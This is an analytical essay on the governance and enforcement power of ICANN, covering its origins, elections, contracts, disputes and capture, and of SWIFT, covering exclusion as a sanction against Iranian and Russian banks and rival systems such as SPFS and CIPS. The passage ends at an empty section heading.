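In the mid-1990s one American company, Network Solutions, registered every name ending in .com, .net or .org under an agreement with the US National Science Foundation. From 1995 it charged $50 a year for each name. Jon Postel edited the RFCs and kept the internet's address records under US government contracts. In 1996 he proposed that up to 50 new companies should run up to 150 new endings. The proposal stalled, and his office and the Internet Society then set up a committee of eleven, which included people from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunication agency, and from the trademark owners' association.

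The committee set out its plan in a memorandum of understanding, the gTLD-MoU, named for generic top-level domains, the endings that belong to no country. Many competing companies would sell names in seven new endings through one shared registry, and buyers would have to accept mediation and arbitration if a trademark owner objected. Satyendra (1997), in *Internet Domain Names*, reports that one committee member opened the signing conference in Geneva by remarking that complex problems have simple solutions that don't work. Tarjanne (1997), the head of the ITU, which hosted the conference, hoped in *Internet Domain Names* that people would one day see the meeting as a historic coming together of the internet and telecommunications.

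The first legal challenge to the plan failed. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that a web designer who said he had already reserved .web asked a California judge to stop the agreement. The judge, who called himself "technically challenged", was reluctant to disrupt the work of experts around the world.

Still, the new endings needed entries in the root. Network Solutions ran the root under its government agreement, and US officials did not let it add them. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright complained in a cable that the ITU's staff had acted without authority from its member states. In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight other root servers to copy the directory from his machine instead of Network Solutions', and they did. US officials had him reverse the change about a week later.

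The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, gave its own explanation of the failure in its June 1998 White Paper, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses*. It noted critics' objections that the committee moved too fast, was dominated by engineers, and gave businesses too little say. Some critics thought the plan burdened trademark owners, and others thought it left the competition problem unsolved. These are mostly complaints about input and throughput, and they were probably fair. But the NTIA's explanation leaves out the government's own part in the failure. The committee could still have failed even if it had consulted everyone, because it didn't control the root and the people who did wanted something else.

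The NTIA invited "Internet stakeholders" to form a private non-profit corporation, based in the United States, whose board would "derive legitimacy from the participation of key stakeholders". The board was to balance address registries, companies that sold domain names, engineers, internet providers and users. Government officials could advise but not vote. According to Burr, an NTIA official who testified to a House subcommittee that June, the 650 or so public comments on an earlier draft showed nearly unanimous support for a private corporation. However, most critics of the proposed division of board seats wanted more for their own group, and the NTIA conceded that no allocation was likely to satisfy them all.

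ICANN's founders incorporated it in California on 30 September 1998. Postel, the one person most of the factions trusted, died two weeks later. Network Solutions, the most important company ICANN was meant to govern, at first refused to recognise it. ITU's *Management of Internet Domain Names and Addresses* (2000) reports that the Commerce Department helped to negotiate a settlement in 1999, in which Network Solutions recognised ICANN, agreed to follow its future policies and pay it fees, and kept the registry for .com, .net and .org until at least November 2003. Network Solutions accepted ICANN on pragmatic grounds, in return for concessions.

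### The user elections

ICANN's first rules reserved nine of the nineteen board seats for directors to be elected by ordinary internet users. Anyone with an email address and a verifiable postal address could join the electorate for free, according to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections*. ICANN (2000) had planned for at least 5,000 members, but about 158,000 people applied, more than the registration system could handle. Of the applicants, 76,502 completed their membership with a code sent by post, and 34,035 of those members voted in October 2000.

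| Region (one director each) | Members | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 321 | 130 |
| Asia, Australia and the Pacific | 38,397 | 17,745 |
| Europe | 23,519 | 11,309 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3,571 | 1,402 |
| North America | 10,694 | 3,449 |

In ICANN's 2000 board election, an African vote had about 136 times the weight of an Asian one. HPCwire (2000) reported complaints that it was hard to register and vote, and that candidates struggled to campaign because ICANN, citing privacy, wouldn't tell them who the voters were. Turnout was 44 percent of members who had completed registration, which the election company called high for a private vote, but 22 percent of those who had applied. The winners included a Fujitsu employee and two outsiders: Karl Auerbach, an American engineer who had criticised ICANN for years, and Andy Mueller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers'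 association.

Users filled five of the nine seats. Later that month, ICANN (2000) announced that four of its unelected original directors would stay on in user seats until November 2002. The White Paper had anticipated that interim directors would step down and stay off the board for a time.

In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, proposed ending the elections. In the *President's Report* (2002) he called the idea of a self-selected electorate "fatally flawed". He argued that no institution could verify voters' identities worldwide, so any faction that signed up enough people could capture the vote. Voters might also choose on grounds unrelated to keeping the directory stable. Three years of debate, including a study by a committee under Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, had produced no agreed method.

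Lynn had good evidence for the first of these points, since 130 people had just chosen a director for a continent. His worry about what voters care about is much weaker, because it would apply to almost any election. He also argued that governments were, for better or worse, the best-established representatives of the public, and proposed that they nominate five directors. CircleID's *The At-Large*, an insider's account from the users' side, recalls reports that ICANN's chief lawyer had already been privately sounding out European Commission officials. Some members of the user movement left at that point.

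ICANN's reform committee dropped the idea of government-chosen directors (Mondaq, *ICANN Committee Refines Governance Reform Proposal*) but did not restore the vote. The board adopted the committee's blueprint on 28 June 2002 (ICANN, *Evolution and Reform*, 2002). Auerbach, still a director, had sued ICANN that March for the right to inspect its corporate records, and a judge ruled in his favour at the end of July. The elected directors left in 2003. A nominating committee now picks eight of the sixteen voting directors, and organised user groups pick one.

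### How the contracts bind

Lynn's report described ICANN as having no coercive tools and needing consent for every agreement. That was true of its dealings with the root server operators, the regional address registries and most managers of country endings such as .de, few of whom had signed anything by early 2002. But companies in the generic endings couldn't do business without a contract with ICANN.

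ICANN signs one kind of contract with registries, the companies that each keep the database for an ending such as .org, and another with registrars, the retailers that sell names to the public. A registry may deal only with registrars that ICANN has accredited. Both contracts require the company to follow "consensus policies" that ICANN adopts later, on a defined range of subjects, after a council of interested groups and then the board have approved them. Registrars must pass some of these policies on to their customers, so the owner of a small website is bound by ICANN's rules without ever having dealt with ICANN.

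ICANN's authority reaches individual holders of domain names through its policy on trademark disputes. A trademark owner who thinks someone has registered a name in bad faith can file a complaint with an approved arbitration body. If the complaint succeeds, the registrar must cancel or transfer the name unless the holder goes to court within ten business days. The arbitrators can act on the name itself, so they need no power over the holder, who may live anywhere.

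ICANN can also punish the companies. It sends a registrar a notice of breach, and if the problem isn't fixed in time, ICANN can withdraw the registrar's accreditation and move its customers to a competitor. This gives ICANN real enforcement power within the generic domain endings. But because companies need accreditation, their signatures on ICANN's contracts are weaker evidence of consent than they would be if the companies had an alternative.

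ICANN had no comparable hold over country endings. Lynn explained in his report that its only tool was to recommend that the US government reassign an ending, which could have disrupted a whole country's internet. He asked governments to press their national managers to sign. He wrote that even ICANN's successes with the companies had all depended on government support, above all from the United States.

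### Governments and the ITU

Governments had a committee at ICANN from the start, although the White Paper had warned against giving them a role in management. The ITU claimed in its report not to know why the committee existed. In 2000 only 25 to 30 governments and intergovernmental bodies participated actively, few of them from developing countries, and officials who were supposed to advise were plainly speaking for their states.

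Many states would have preferred the ITU, where each of them has a vote. Their main complaint was that the United States had authority over changes to the root, which the Commerce Department had said it had no plans to give up. According to the ITU's report, removing a country's domain ending from the root would come close to disconnecting the country. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in Tunis in 2005, Brazil, China, Iran and others pressed for intergovernmental control. The compromise left ICANN in place and created an Internet Governance Forum, which can discuss any issue but has no power to make decisions.

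ICANN's defenders have always relied on comparing it with a treaty organisation, which Lynn called the default alternative and a worse one. This argument rests on ICANN's results. It persuades people who already dislike the ITU, but it gives ICANN little reason to improve beyond staying ahead of the ITU.

Edward Snowden's disclosure of American surveillance in 2013 finally pushed the US government to act. That October the heads of ICANN, the IETF and the regional address registries jointly called for ICANN's functions to become global. In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it would let its contract with ICANN lapse if the internet community agreed on a replacement for the NTIA's role, and that it would not accept one led by governments.

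### The .africa ruling

While that work went on, a dispute over one domain ending tested ICANN's system of independent review. Anyone materially harmed by a board decision who thinks it broke ICANN's articles or bylaws can ask for a panel of arbitrators. The panel checks whether the board followed those rules, not whether it made a good choice.

In 2012 ICANN invited applications for new domain endings. DotConnectAfrica, a charity registered in Mauritius, and ZACR, a South African registry supported by the African Union Commission, both applied for .africa. In April 2013 the governments' committee unanimously advised the board that DotConnectAfrica's application should not proceed. Under the programme's rules, this created a strong presumption against the application. A committee of the board rejected it in June and declined to reconsider in August. DotConnectAfrica asked for a review that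 October.

ICANN signed a contract with ZACR in March 2014 without waiting for the outcome of the review, two days earlier than planned and one day after DotConnectAfrica had asked it to hold off. The panel ordered ICANN to stop, and ICANN then maintained that panel rulings were only advisory. The panel disagreed, partly because applicants had to give up their right to sue, so advisory rulings would have left them with "a remedial scheme with no teeth".

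At the hearing the arbitrators asked Heather Dryden, the former chair of the governments' committee, why the committee had objected. She said that it had given no reasons and did not have to, and that governments don't evaluate one another's concerns. She said of the African Union's rights in the committee, "We leave things unclear so we don't have conflict." In the *Final Declaration* (2015) from ICDR, the arbitration centre that ran the case, the panel held unanimously that the board had broken ICANN's own rules on fairness and transparency. DotConnectAfrica had received no notice and no chance to speak before the committee reached its position, and the board had not tried to investigate. The panel recommended that ICANN resume the application and keep .africa out of the root in the meantime.

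A week later ICANN (2015) announced that it would do both. According to BTW Media, ICANN repaid DotConnectAfrica $198,046 in costs. ICANN had to bear the full cost of the proceedings, which was more than $400,000 according to *ICANN Accountability Deficits Revealed in .AFRICA Panel Ruling* by NCUC, the group that represents non-commercial users.

The applicant gained little else. Its application failed because it couldn't show enough support from African governments, which the programme required for a regional name. It sued in California, where a judge for months blocked ICANN from assigning .africa, but ZACR launched the domain in 2017. Murphy (2015) reports that the African Union Commission angrily called ICANN's accountability process "dysfunctional". Documents also showed that ICANN staff had drafted a letter of support for the Commission to send. ICANN said it would have done the same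 for the applicant.

The two complaints appeal to different kinds of legitimacy. The panel cared about throughput, and ICANN had failed by that standard. The Commission spoke for most of the continent's governments and saw a private panel delaying their choice on behalf of an applicant with almost no support. Both had a point. The panel at least left the choice open, and DotConnectAfrica lost on a rule it had known when it applied. ICANN also followed a ruling it had insisted was not binding, though the ruling cost it some money and embarrassed it but did not change who got the name.

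### After the US contract

The contract between the NTIA and ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. Four American states had sued to keep it in place, but a federal judge in Texas denied their request the day before it ended.

ICANN had to accept new bylaws in exchange. Panel rulings became binding and enforceable in court. Five groups, representing address registries, country domains, generic domains, users and governments, gained the power to reject budgets and remove directors, including the whole board at once. The board now needs a 60 percent vote to reject the governments' unanimous advice, but their committee must explain its advice in writing. That requirement would have changed the .africa hearing considerably. Governments also cannot vote with the other groups on whether to challenge a board decision that carried out their advice.

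The changes brought ICANN closer to the arrangement Bernstein describes, in which the community a body governs can hold it to its rules, but they didn't bring back voters. Most of the people who can use these powers work in the domain name business or attend ICANN's meetings as part of their jobs, because few others have the time.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested the claim that ICANN was now independent. In late February 2022 Ukraine's government asked it to remove .ru from the internet. ICANN refused within days, saying that its role was to keep the system working and that it had no authority to impose sanctions. That same week, the European Union was cutting several Russian banks off SWIFT, with the cooperation of the public authorities that oversee SWIFT. ICANN's refusal was probably necessary if states hostile to the United States were to go on relying on a root zone managed from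 California.

### The sale of .org

Public Interest Registry, a non-profit that belongs to the Internet Society, has run .org since 2003. In June 2019 ICANN's staff renewed its contract without the old limit on price rises, though nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments had opposed the change. In November the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Charities, which include many of .org's best-known users, protested. They pointed out that Ethos had close links to former ICANN executives, including Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016.

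The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN postponed its decision several times while it asked for more information. On 15 April 2020, days before a planned vote, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, whose office supervises the state's non-profit corporations, including ICANN, wrote to urge it to refuse. His letter criticised the secrecy around Ethos and its investors, and the debt the sale would place on the registry.

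ICANN's board withheld consent on 30 April. It cited the change from a non-profit to a company that must serve its investors, the $360 million of debt, and the lack of a convincing plan to protect .org's users. These were good reasons, but a state official with power over ICANN had just sent a letter telling it to use its contractual power to refuse, and nobody can tell what the board would have done without that letter. ICANN's supporters present the refusal as the system working.

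Namecheap, a registrar, asked for an independent review of ICANN's decision to remove the price limits. In December 2022 the panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws by making that decision without an open process.

### Whose interests ICANN serves

A rule-maker is captured when it comes to serve the firms it governs. People have worried about this happening to ICANN since it began. In July 1999 the US Department of Commerce (1999) assured Congress that it was working to ensure that the new body's process "protects against capture by a self-interested faction". Three groups have most often been accused of capturing ICANN.

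Verisign has run .com, which has more than 150 million names, since it bought Network Solutions in 2000. Its contract renews automatically unless it commits a serious breach, so ICANN has never put .com out to tender. ICANN did put .net out to tender once, in 2005, and Verisign kept it only after cutting its price from $6 a name to $4.25. The Commerce Department, which kept its own agreement with Verisign after 2016, froze the wholesale price of .com at $7.85 in 2012. In 2018 the department agreed to rises of up to 7 percent in four years out of every six, and ICANN put the same terms in its contract in 2020. Verisign used all four rises, and by September 2024 a name cost $10.26. Its operating profit that year was about 68 percent of revenue. The terms allow four more rises from October 2026, which could take the price to about $13.40.

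Competing endings put little pressure on the price of .com, because a business whose customers know its .com address can't easily move. Some commenters on the NTIA's 1998 draft predicted this, warning that names people couldn't take with them would turn each registry into a natural monopoly. Verisign replies, correctly, that .com has never gone down in more than 25 years and that many competing endings cost more. A safe registry is a public benefit, but a tender would presumably have produced one too, at a lower price, so the terms look like entrenchment. ICANN answers that it isn't a price regulator, and the US government did write the pricing terms. But ICANN accepted them, in a deal that also brought it $20 million from Verisign over five years.

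Trademark owners have done well out of the dispute policy. The ITU reported more than 850 cases in its first months, most of which ended with the complainant getting the name. The complainant also chooses the arbitration body. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, found in 2001 that complainants won about 83 percent of cases before a single arbitrator, whom the arbitration body picks, and about 60 percent before panels of three, which both sides help select. The comparison isn't clean, because holders who pay for a larger panel probably have better cases. Many holders never reply, which suggests that a lot of them are squatters with no defence. A fee of about $1,500 is also far better than a lawsuit abroad for a small business whose name someone has taken. The policy therefore benefits the public as well as trademark owners, and the tilt in how arbitrators are chosen would be easy to remove.

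Peter Dengate Thrush chaired ICANN's board when it approved the programme of new domain name endings in June 2011. Within weeks he became chairman of a company that planned to apply for dozens of them. ICANN had no rule covering such moves until that December, when it barred directors who approve an application from working for the applicant for a year.

ICANN's strongest defence is its record on competition. Before 1999, every buyer of a .com name paid Network Solutions at least $35 a year. By May 2000 ICANN had accredited over a hundred registrars, and retail prices soon fell below $10. It has also opened the market in domain endings, though slowly, with the thousandth new ending added in May 2016 (ICANN 2023). A body that only served its incumbents wouldn't have done this. Still, ICANN's budget comes mostly from fees on names, so it gains when the industry sells more of them, and it has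 found it easier to add competitors than to restrain the largest existing firm.

### The new round and the disputes of 2025 and 2026

ICANN scheduled its second large round of new domain endings to open on 30 April 2026. It raised the application fee to $227,000, from $185,000 in 2012, with a discount for some non-profits and applicants from poorer countries. It also banned private auctions. In the first round, companies that wanted the same ending could hold one and share the winner's payment among the losers, so some insiders earned millions from endings they never ran. This time ICANN will hold any auctions itself.

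The first round isn't quite over. In 2016 a company won the auction for .web with a bid of $135 million, and Verisign turned out to have supplied the money. The runner-up asked for an independent review, and the panel found in 2021 that ICANN had broken its bylaws by failing to decide whether the arrangement was allowed. ICANN's board then decided that it was allowed, and the runner-up began a second review. If Verisign, which operates .com, ends up with .web, it will own the ending that many people in 1997 expected to be .com's main competitor.

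Internet addresses have caused more trouble lately than domain names. AFRINIC, Africa's internet address registry, has spent years in litigation with one of its largest address holders, and a court in Mauritius put it into receivership in 2023. The receiver annulled its board election in June 2025 after a dispute over proxy votes. ICANN threatened to review AFRINIC's status as a regional registry, and AFRINIC elected a new board in September. ICANN had recognised AFRINIC but never supervised it closely. The 2001 rules ICANN was working from covered how to recognise a regional registry but hardly mentioned what to do if one failed. The regional registries have since been drafting replacement rules.

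Governments had another chance to change the arrangement in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly reviewed the results of the Tunis summit after twenty years. They made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and left the root with ICANN.

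## Enforcement by exclusion: SWIFT

ICANN can put a registrar out of business because nobody else can accredit it. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries messages between banks, can badly damage a bank by disconnecting it, and has disconnected dozens since 2012. It has almost always done so under government orders or pressure, and hardly ever to enforce its own rules.

### What enforcement takes

Enforcement power is the ability to detect breaches and impose consequences that change behaviour. Somebody must also decide whether a breach took place, which is awkward for an industry body because the people judging the accused firm often work for its competitors. The IETF mostly avoids this problem because a router that doesn't follow the Internet Protocol fails to connect, so nobody needs to rule on the breach.

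A body can penalise a breach in several ways. It can fine the firm, but a member that is free to resign may do so instead of paying. It can publicise the breach, but the harm to the firm then depends on how its customers, investors and regulators react. It can go to court, which is slow and requires a court with jurisdiction over the firm. Or it can exclude the firm, which takes no police or bailiffs because the body only has to stop providing a service.

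Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, trace exclusion from medieval Iceland and the law of the Catholic Church to modern public law. They define outcasting as denying the disobedient the benefits of cooperation and membership. Their summary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also titled *Outcasting* (2011), distinguishes it from mere shaming. Their example is the World Trade Organization, whose rules let a state that wins a dispute withdraw trade concessions from the loser. A reply on the same blog, *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (2011), attributes the force of exclusion to the interdependence that makes cooperation valuable. If that is right, an expulsion clause gives a body this power only if its members already need what the body provides.

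The safety-testing example in the first section shows how much deterrence depends on a firm's need for the service. Skipping the test brought a firm an extra 1, so a penalty F deterred it only if p × F was above 1, where p was the chance of detection. Suppose the penalty is ten years without a service that is worth 2 a year more to the firm than its best alternative. F is then 20 (ignoring interest), and a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough, because 0.1 × 20 = 2. If a rival service improves until the original is worth only 0.5 a year more, F falls to 5, p × F falls to 0.5, and the firm skips the test, even though the body has the same legal right to expel it.

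Exclusion is also hard to scale down for a small offence, hurts the excluded firm's innocent customers and trading partners, and leaves the body that imposes it knowing less about what the firm does next.

### From telex to a shared network

In the 1960s banks sent each other payment instructions by telex, a network of connected teleprinters. According to Scott and Zachariadis's *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)*, one cross-border payment could take more than ten messages, each written in whatever form the sender liked. Clerks used printed tables to calculate a code by hand for each message, to prove that it was genuine.

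By the early 1970s international trade was growing fast enough to overwhelm the telex network, so 68 banks from the United States and Europe paid for a joint study of a replacement. Johannes Kraa, a Dutch banker, argued that the banks should own the new network together. On 3 May 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT. They put its headquarters near Brussels, partly to avoid choosing between New York and London.

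First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, hedged by helping to fund the joint study while developing its own message system, MARTI. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) attributes the other banks' decision to build SWIFT to their fear of depending on MARTI. The dates in Scott and Zachariadis suggest that this fear did more to get banks to commit to SWIFT than to found it. MARTI was running only by mid-1974, and the bank then told its correspondents, the banks abroad with which it exchanged payments, to use it by 31 March 1975, after which it would send back instructions in any other format. One banker recalled that nobody in his right mind would make himself "captive to one correspondent".

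Citibank's threat of exclusion failed because the other banks had an alternative. Scott and Zachariadis call what followed a landslide, although SWIFT's membership rose only from 239 to 270 by the end of 1975. Citibank's closure of MARTI in 1977, the year SWIFT carried its first message, is better evidence that the threat failed. By then 518 institutions had joined SWIFT, according to the company's timeline, *Our story*. SWIFT now reports more than 11,000 in over 200 countries and territories.

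The banks also had to agree on what a message should look like. Each country tried to impose its own national format, and in the end every bank had to change its procedures. SWIFT's formats divide a payment instruction into fixed fields for the amount, the currency, the date and the parties, so that a computer can read it without a clerk. Most of the format requirements are coordination rules, and SWIFT's computers enforce them, for example by rejecting a message that lacks a required field.

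### What a SWIFT message does

Suppose a German importer owes a Brazilian supplier a million dollars. Neither the importer's bank nor the supplier's can create dollars, so each keeps an account at a correspondent bank in New York. For simplicity, assume they use the same one.

The importer asks its German bank to pay. The bank takes the money from the importer's account and sends a SWIFT message asking the New York bank to move a million dollars from the German bank's account to the Brazilian bank's. SWIFT checks the format, confirms that the message comes from the German bank, keeps a record and delivers it. The New York bank decides whether to carry out the instruction, partly by checking the names against sanctions lists. If it agrees, it lowers the German bank's balance and raises the Brazilian bank's on its own books, and sends a message to the Brazilian bank, which credits the supplier.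 If the two banks used different correspondents in New York, those correspondents would also have to settle with each other through an American payment system.

SWIFT transmits payment instructions but doesn't move money. A disconnected bank still owns its dollars in New York, and it can still send instructions by email, telex or phone. But the New York bank built its systems to act on authenticated messages in a standard format. It would have to check any other instruction by hand, as banks did in the 1960s, and it no longer has the staff for that. It would also be taking a real risk of fraud for a customer whose disconnection suggests legal trouble. Many correspondent banks would stop processing the disconnected bank's payments.

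In some countries, disconnection could also affect domestic payments. More than 70 payment systems, including Britain's main system for large payments, have used an arrangement in which SWIFT holds a payment message and sends a copy to the institution that settles the payment, usually the central bank. SWIFT delivers the original once that institution confirms.

### Owners and overseers

SWIFT's users own it, and it reallocates their shares every three years according to what each has paid for network services. The six countries with the most shares nominate two directors each and the next ten nominate one each, filling 22 of the 25 seats. All the other countries in the network share the remaining three. In 2013 the top six were the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. The arrangement suits a utility, since the heaviest users pay most of its costs. The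 price of a message, after rebates, fell from 26 US cents in 2001 to 4 cents in 2012.

A seat on SWIFT's board brings little protection from exclusion, however. Russian banks sent enough traffic to earn one in 2015, but SWIFT began cutting them off in 2022.

SWIFT holds no deposits and settles no payments, so bank supervisors do not regulate it directly. Since 1998 the central banks of the Group of Ten, a set of large industrial economies, have overseen it together, with Belgium's in the lead. In 2012 they added a forum that includes more central banks. They look at whether the network is secure, confidential and always available. They have left to governments the political question of whether SWIFT should cut off a particular country.

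### Who may join and who may read the messages

In 1994 the French post office, La Poste, which offered banking services, applied to join SWIFT. SWIFT consulted its French user group, whose members were already on the network, and rejected the application on the grounds that La Poste was not a regular bank. La Poste complained to the European Commission, which opened formal proceedings in March 1997. The Commission found that SWIFT held a dominant position, that its admission criteria were unjustified, and that it had applied them unfairly. SWIFT disagreed but promised to admit any institution that met the European Monetary Institute's criteria for joining domestic payment systems, and the Commission suspended the case in October 1997.

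SWIFT's members had let competitors advise on whether a rival could use a service it needed, so the refusal looks like entrenchment, and an outside authority had to correct it. SWIFT had itself complained to the Commission in the 1970s about state telephone monopolies that wanted to charge it by volume to protect their telex revenue. *Origins and development of SWIFT, 1973–2009* (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012) reports later accusations that SWIFT's established system was stifling innovation, and concern that banks dominated its governance. SWIFT responded by creating new categories of membership. Open admission is fairer, but it also made the network harder to do without, and so made exclusion more damaging.

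Governments were interested in SWIFT's messages before they were interested in exclusion. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, asked whether SWIFT's data could help trace criminals. SWIFT replied that it was only a carrier and that investigators should ask the banks, but it agreed to add a compulsory field naming whoever ordered a payment.

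After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that SWIFT could not easily refuse, because it kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. SWIFT complied in secret, after negotiating limits on how officials could search the data. The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006, and in September Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had not fully complied with European data protection law. The commission largely reversed itself in 2008, after a longer investigation. By January 2010 SWIFT had rebuilt its network so that messages within Europe stayed out of the United States. In February the European Parliament rejected a first agreement on continued American access, but a revised one, with a European official monitoring the searches, took effect in August.

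European officials mostly came to think the programme was useful against terrorism, and they may have been right. But SWIFT's users had relied on a promise of confidentiality without knowing about the exception.

### SWIFT's own rules

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to order payments of about $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Fed blocked most of them, but $81 million disappeared in the Philippines. The network had worked as designed, since the messages came from the right terminal with valid credentials.

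SWIFT then wrote compulsory security controls for its users. These are closer to a restraint rule than a message format is, because a bank that spends less on security keeps the savings, while a theft damages everyone's trust in the messages. Each user must declare every year whether it complies. Other users can ask to see the declaration, and SWIFT can report a user to its supervisor for not making one. SWIFT reported that 89 percent of its users, who sent 99 percent of its traffic, had made declarations by the first deadline, at the end of 2017. It later required an independent assessment to support each declaration, because a bank could easily overstate its own compliance.

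SWIFT could have threatened to disconnect the remaining 11 percent, but it relied mostly on publicity and public supervisors. Its reluctance to exclude its own members is understandable, because it is a cooperative whose purpose is to connect everyone.

### Iran in 2012 and 2018

In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, an American campaign group led by former officials, wrote to SWIFT demanding that it expel Iranian banks. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other institutions used the network, and they sent about 1.16 million messages in 2010. SWIFT's bylaws already let it expel a user that might harm its reputation, for instance one under sanctions, but it did not do so. It replied that it was neutral and obeyed the law wherever it operated.

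On 2 February the US Senate's banking committee approved a bill that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. SWIFT said it would carry out whatever legal framework the United States and the European Union agreed on. On 15 March the EU decided to ban financial messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. As a Belgian company, SWIFT now had to comply, and it cut the banks off within days. Lázaro Campos, its chief executive, called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

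It is hard to tell how much damage the disconnection did, because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that July, and both the EU and the United States had frozen the assets of Iran's central bank. Scott and Zachariadis add that some Iranian organisations challenged their place on the EU's list and others found different ways to move money. But Iran's negotiators gave priority to getting back into SWIFT, which is decent evidence that losing access had hurt. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme.

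In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement, and the US Treasury warned SWIFT that it could face sanctions if it served the Iranian banks the United States was about to blacklist. This time the EU opposed the exclusion. It still supported the agreement, and in August it extended a law to forbid European companies from complying with the American sanctions. In November SWIFT suspended the banks anyway. It called the step regrettable and said it was acting to protect the stability of the wider financial system, which avoided any admission that it was complying with the sanctions.

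The 2012 and 2018 disconnections looked the same to an Iranian bank, but people had much better reason to accept the first, even if they disliked it. In 2012, representatives of elected governments had made a public rule that the banks could contest in the EU's courts, and some did. In 2018, no law binding SWIFT in Belgium required the suspension, so the banks had no comparable decision to challenge.

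### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a service or permission that firms cannot do without and that one body can withhold. Farrell and Newman explain how one can arise without anybody planning it. Banks join the network that other banks already use, so one network becomes central and the rest disappear. The founders of SWIFT wanted cheaper payments, and the network they built carries most of the world's bank messages. A government with legal power over such a network can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut an opponent out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

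In their account, a company's central position gives a government power only if the government also has laws and agencies that let it give the company orders. They compare SWIFT with the internet, where American companies hold central positions. The United States collected a great deal of data from these companies, but it had committed itself to an open internet and had few legal tools for cutting other countries off. They expected the United States and its allies to be able to use both effects with SWIFT "so long as they agree".

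The 2018 Iran case fits that condition poorly, as they partly acknowledge in their own article, because the United States got its way even though its allies disagreed. A likely explanation is that the United States had a second chokepoint, access to dollars. SWIFT's directors work for large international banks, almost all of which need accounts in New York to deal in dollars. American sanctions could have reached the directors personally or through their employers, so SWIFT was exposed despite its European headquarters.

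The argument also explains why SWIFT found its own power so hard to control. Blanche Petre, its general counsel, warned after 2012 that SWIFT could lose its neutrality and its network could fragment if it were repeatedly used for sanctions. Campos went further and predicted that global organisations would end because politicians would misuse them.

### Russia

Western politicians first talked about disconnecting Russia from SWIFT in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. They did not do so, but Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system, SPFS, that year. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to cut off seven Russian banks from 12 March, including VTB, the second largest. It added three more in June, including Sberbank, the largest.

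The EU at first exempted Sberbank from its SWIFT ban, and it exempted Gazprombank throughout 2022, because European companies used both banks to pay for Russian oil and gas. Cutting a bank off from SWIFT also disrupts payments by everyone who needs to pay it. The EU's threat to cut off a Russian bank was therefore most credible where Europe needed the connection least.

The disconnections hurt Russia but did not end the war. Russia earned a record trade surplus in 2022 because energy prices soared, and its importers moved their payments to banks that were still connected. We cannot isolate the effect of the disconnections from that of other sanctions, above all the freezing of about $300 billion of the central bank's reserves. If enforcement power means changing behaviour and not just hurting the offender, the Russian case is weak evidence that exclusion provides it. But a government fighting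 a war will bear losses that no bank would accept to avoid, say, a security audit.

### Do the excluded build their own?

The standard objection to exclusion is that it encourages users to build an alternative, after which exclusion no longer works. The logic is sound, because a bank or government should pay for a substitute once the expected loss from exclusion is greater than the cost of building one. Each disconnection raises everyone's estimate of the chance of being excluded.

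| System | Began | Run by | What it does | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 1977 | Cooperative that its users own | Carries messages | More than 11,000 institutions |
| SPFS | 2014 | Russia's central bank | Carries messages | 557 in early 2024, of which 159 were foreign, from 20 countries |
| CIPS | 2015 | Company under China's central bank | Settles payments in yuan and carries messages | About 170 direct and 1,500 indirect in 2025 |

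SPFS kept payments inside Russia going, as intended, but it has done much less abroad. Governments that control a chokepoint can also punish those who go around it. In June 2024 the EU banned EU companies outside Russia from connecting to SPFS, and that November the US Treasury warned foreign banks that they could face sanctions for joining.

CIPS, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, is a more serious rival. It handled 175 trillion yuan in 2024, about $24 trillion, more than double the 80 trillion of 2021. But its traffic had already grown by 76 percent in 2021, before the Russian disconnections, a faster rate than in any of the three years that followed. China's wish to have its currency used abroad explains much of the growth, and Russia's move to trading in yuan explains some of the rest. CIPS settles roughly $100 billion per working day, while the main private system for dollars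 in New York settles nearly $2 trillion. CIPS also relies partly on SWIFT itself. By a common 2022 estimate, about four in five of its payments still used SWIFT messages at some stage.

Even a complete substitute for SWIFT's messages would not have solved Russia's problem. In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's war industry, and during 2024 many Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments. Although these banks had CIPS, they feared losing access to the dollar.

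In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran without sending money across borders. It completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

The objection is right that exclusion pushes banks toward alternatives to SWIFT, but so far this has happened more slowly than it implies. The early users of an alternative are mostly banks that have already been excluded, and a network of those banks is not much use to anyone else. The danger for SWIFT is that a large economy that has never been excluded moves to an alternative to avoid the risk of exclusion. China is the obvious candidate, and it could build on its existing payment system, CIPS.

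### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

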